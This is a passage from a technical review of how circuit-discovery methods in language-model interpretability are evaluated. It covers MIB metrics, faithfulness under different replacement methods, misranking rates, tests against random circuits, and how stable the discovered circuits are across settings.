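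A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. MIB summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards a large logit difference, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the model, so a lower CMD is better. The table compares results on the IOI task.

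| Method | Built-in circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching did worse than random scores on the built-in circuit but had the best (lowest) CMD on GPT-2 small, so failure on a known circuit doesn't guarantee failure elsewhere. For the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested on all three models, rankings on the built-in circuit correlate with rankings on Qwen-2.5 (rank correlation 0.65) but not with rankings on GPT-2 small (−0.03).

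Part of the mismatch in rankings may come from the measures, since AUROC scores edges and CMD scores behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Still, if the methods' ranking doesn't carry over reliably, there is little reason to trust that their exact error rates will. A known circuit is more useful for finding specific faults, such as a method's consistent failure to recover backup components.

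MIB's other track tests whether researchers can locate a specified variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. SAE features did no better at this than the model's raw dimensions.

### What the current leaderboard measures

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports CMD scores of 0.02 or 0.03 (lower is better) for all the leading entries on IOI in GPT-2 small, which leaves little room for improvement. One entry removed edges whose effect changed sign between resamples of the prompts. It did very well on IOI in all four models, but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where plain EAP scored 0.09.

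The methods still differ in their CPR scores. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns one importance score per component or edge. Each training step draws a random circuit size, mostly replaces everything ranked below the cut-off, and adjusts the scores to favour the correct answer.

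A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. An average of 5.6 therefore means the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. That may be useful for finding components that help with a task, but it is not evidence that the circuits describe the model more accurately. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, calculate that most of the method's CPR lead comes from this overshoot. Across the 15 combinations of model and task they tested, the method had the highest CPR and the worst CMD. They are promoting a rival method, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge the same flaw in CPR.

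Both summaries also give half their weight to circuits with more than 50% of the edges and only a twentieth to circuits with less than 5%. The published IOI circuit has about 3% of the edges. Arora et al. and Vaidyanathan et al. therefore each propose a summary on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight.

### Replacing everything outside the circuit

MIB's faithfulness compares two answers. A stricter version compares the full output distributions. Let $p_M(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the intact model gives to output $y$ on prompt $x$, and $p_{S,a}(y \mid x)$ the probability when only circuit $S$ is intact and replacement method $a$ supplies everything else. Geng and colleagues define faithfulness as the negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts:

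$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p_M(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{p_{S,a}(y \mid x)}$$

The maximum is 0, when the distributions are identical.

Three replacement methods are common. Resampling uses the signal from another prompt, called the donor. The model really produces this signal, but it may carry conflicting information, such as a different name. Mean replacement uses the average signal over many prompts, which removes the conflict but may give later components an input that no prompt would produce. Zero replacement removes the signal, including any constant part that later components need.

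The result also depends on which edges count as outside the circuit. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, for copying circuits, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A high score may therefore come from a much larger circuit than the one the researcher describes.

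### When the less accurate circuit scores higher

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness can be used to pick the better of two circuits of the same size. They used ten InterpBench tasks and four published tasks: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a span of years with a later year), Docstring (predicting a variable name in Python documentation) and Acronym (predicting an acronym's letters). They made edited versions of each reference circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others from outside the circuit.

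They measured a circuit's quality, $Q$, as the share of unseen prompts on which it gives the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, $Q$ is the share of answers that give a valid later year. They always measured $Q$ with resampling, and called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower $Q$ had the higher faithfulness. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among edited circuits.

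| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks, range | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

With zero replacement on Greater-Than, faithfulness ranked pairs of circuits correctly slightly less often than chance, and in misranked pairs the circuit with the higher faithfulness had a $Q$ that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. On one InterpBench task, 71.7% of the edited circuits scored above the built-in mechanism under zero replacement, although their $Q$ was 61 points lower on average. Such extreme cases may occur because components outside the circuit can add constants in these models, and zero replacement removes them.

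Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method produced. These are the results for the four published tasks:

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
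| Edge-SP (learned mask) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The losses behind the resampling rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are small, even though the rates look worse than those for edited circuits. The test used 100 prompts with three donors each, which gives 300 answers on a task with one answer per prompt, so one percentage point is three answers. Differences this small could easily reverse with new prompts. Circuits from one method also tend to be similarly good, which makes them harder to rank than circuits with up to 75% of their parts replaced.

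Some reversals can also occur because faithfulness and $Q$ measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has an almost perfect faithfulness of −0.0008 but prefers the wrong answer, while one that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 prefers the right answer but has a faithfulness of −0.49. Geng and colleagues recognise this possibility. Replacing KL divergence with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities gave similar rates, 16.4% and 17.6% for the discovered circuits under resampling.

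Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Even under resampling, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits on the published tasks involved a loss of at least five points. $Q$ stayed the same throughout, so changes in it can't explain the much higher rates under zero replacement.

Misranking rates measured on known circuits may not hold for other circuits. In the study, the rate under resampling, pooled over the four discovery methods, was 8.7% on InterpBench and 18.0% on the published tasks. A researcher who calibrated on InterpBench would have underestimated the rate on the published tasks by about half. The two sets of tasks differ in more than how the models got their circuits, so the gap may have other causes.

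### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to "context distortion", in which the replacement signals change the inputs of the components that stay in the circuit. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits with a loss of at least 0.5 points whose wrong order persisted on unseen prompts. They restored the original signals on some of the excluded connections without changing either circuit. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of connections on one group of prompts, then checked the successful sets on another.

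Restoration reversed the wrong order in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 of them, it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the connections into a single component. The order of two circuits can therefore depend on a few signals outside both circuits.

Geng and colleagues selected persistent misrankings, so the 96 cases do not represent all misranked pairs. Success may also be fairly easy with 50 attempts to change which of two circuits ranks first. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoration specifically corrects errors or reverses any fragile ranking. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit would never have computed.

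A more basic limitation is that $Q$ depends on an intervention. If resampling distorts a circuit's inputs, the circuit judged better may just be the one less affected by resampled signals. The rates are also specific to the pools of circuits used, in which each circuit appears in many pairs. Because different circuits can produce the same behaviour, even a perfect $Q$ wouldn't prove that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses. Conversely, the published Docstring circuit has a $Q$ of only 34%, and three of the four discovery methods scored higher on average.

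### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit's faithfulness score means little unless we know how random circuits score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested whether published circuits were more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. To pass at the 5% significance level, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of 100 sampled random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. This result is less impressive than it sounds because a random circuit of that size would still omit about a tenth of the IOI circuit's edges.

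They also applied three stricter tests. Equivalence requires that the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often. Independence requires that the model's performance without the circuit be unrelated to the full model's performance. Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than edges from random paths added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
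|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr results show that a correct circuit can pass the tests, but a circuit that fails may still be close to the model. The equivalence test does not account for the size of differences, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant departure from that property, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real departure.

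A circuit can also fail the minimality test because of redundancy. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI edges and half of the Greater-Than edges with little effect on faithfulness. Some of those edges may be superfluous, and others may have backups that compensate for their removal.

Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model is a separate test that can also mislead. Shi and colleagues found that, under resampling, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing GPT-2 small's backup name movers had a larger effect than replacing its name movers (0.74 compared with 0.14), because the backups compensated when the name movers were replaced. When they prevented randomly chosen later components from compensating by holding them at their original values, replacing the name movers had the larger effect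 (1.16 compared with 0.60).

Removing a component may also have a large effect because every task depends on it. Replacing GPT-2 small's first feed-forward block disrupts every task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. They therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task being studied.

Comparison with random circuits can also show that a circuit that performs well is not unusual. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit of six attention heads in a model that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. With only those heads, the model had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with an average of 0.869 for 200 random sets of six. But eight of the random sets did at least as well as the circuit. With a 90% threshold, the circuit would pass the test that Shi and colleagues used, but with a 95% threshold it would not.

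All these comparisons use random circuits in the same trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the whole interpretability method on randomised versions of the model, such as ones with random weights. If the method finds equally convincing explanations in those versions, its result on the trained model is not evidence of a learned mechanism. With $B$ randomised models, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 models are just enough to get below the usual 5% level.

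### Stability across prompts and settings

A circuit can outperform every random circuit and still depend on how the researcher ran the search. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices in finding circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, including the search objective, replacement method, measure, size threshold and prompts. Of the 15,840 combinations of these choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

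That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. If one circuit has 25 times as many edges as another, their overlap can't exceed 4%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. By Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, 47% of all pairs differ in size by at least that factor, so the median would have been close to 4% almost regardless of which edges the searches selected.

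Comparing circuits of the same size is more informative. Mahale classified each circuit by whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two circuits of the same size fell into different classes 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but a researcher who chose different, equally defensible settings would often have located the behaviour in another part of the model.

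Mahale also reports that the circuits agreed barely more than chance on which prompts they answered correctly (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This seems to conflict with Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that their Pythia circuits worked on each other's prompts. However, the random seed in Mahale's study also selected the prompts. If the comparison matched answers to different prompts, agreement would be near chance whatever the circuits did.

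In Mahale's results, standardising the prompts or the seed barely changed how often two settings led to different conclusions. Standardising the measure helped most, but it only reduced the rate from 73% to 59%, counting disagreements about circuit size. Rerunning a search with new prompts is therefore a weak check if every run uses the same measure and replacement method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns more generally that relying on a single unstable estimate can create unjustified confidence. Mahale's results cover one model and one task, so they don't show how unstable other circuits are.

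### Which errors each test can detect

Each test misses different errors, so they work best in combination.

| Test | Error it can detect | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search in a model with a known circuit | The method misses or adds parts even when the answer is known | Different error rates in naturally trained models |
| Faithfulness under replacement | The circuit lacks something the behaviour needs | Missing backups, superfluous parts, and effects of the replacement signals |
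| Removal of the circuit | Other routes can still produce the behaviour | Damage to components that every task needs |
| Random circuits of equal size | Most circuits would score as well | An incomplete circuit, or another that works equally well |
| Same method on randomised models | The method finds explanations where nothing was learned | Mistakes that occur only in trained models |
| New prompts and settings | The conclusion depends on one choice | A mistake common to all the settings, such as overlooking backups |
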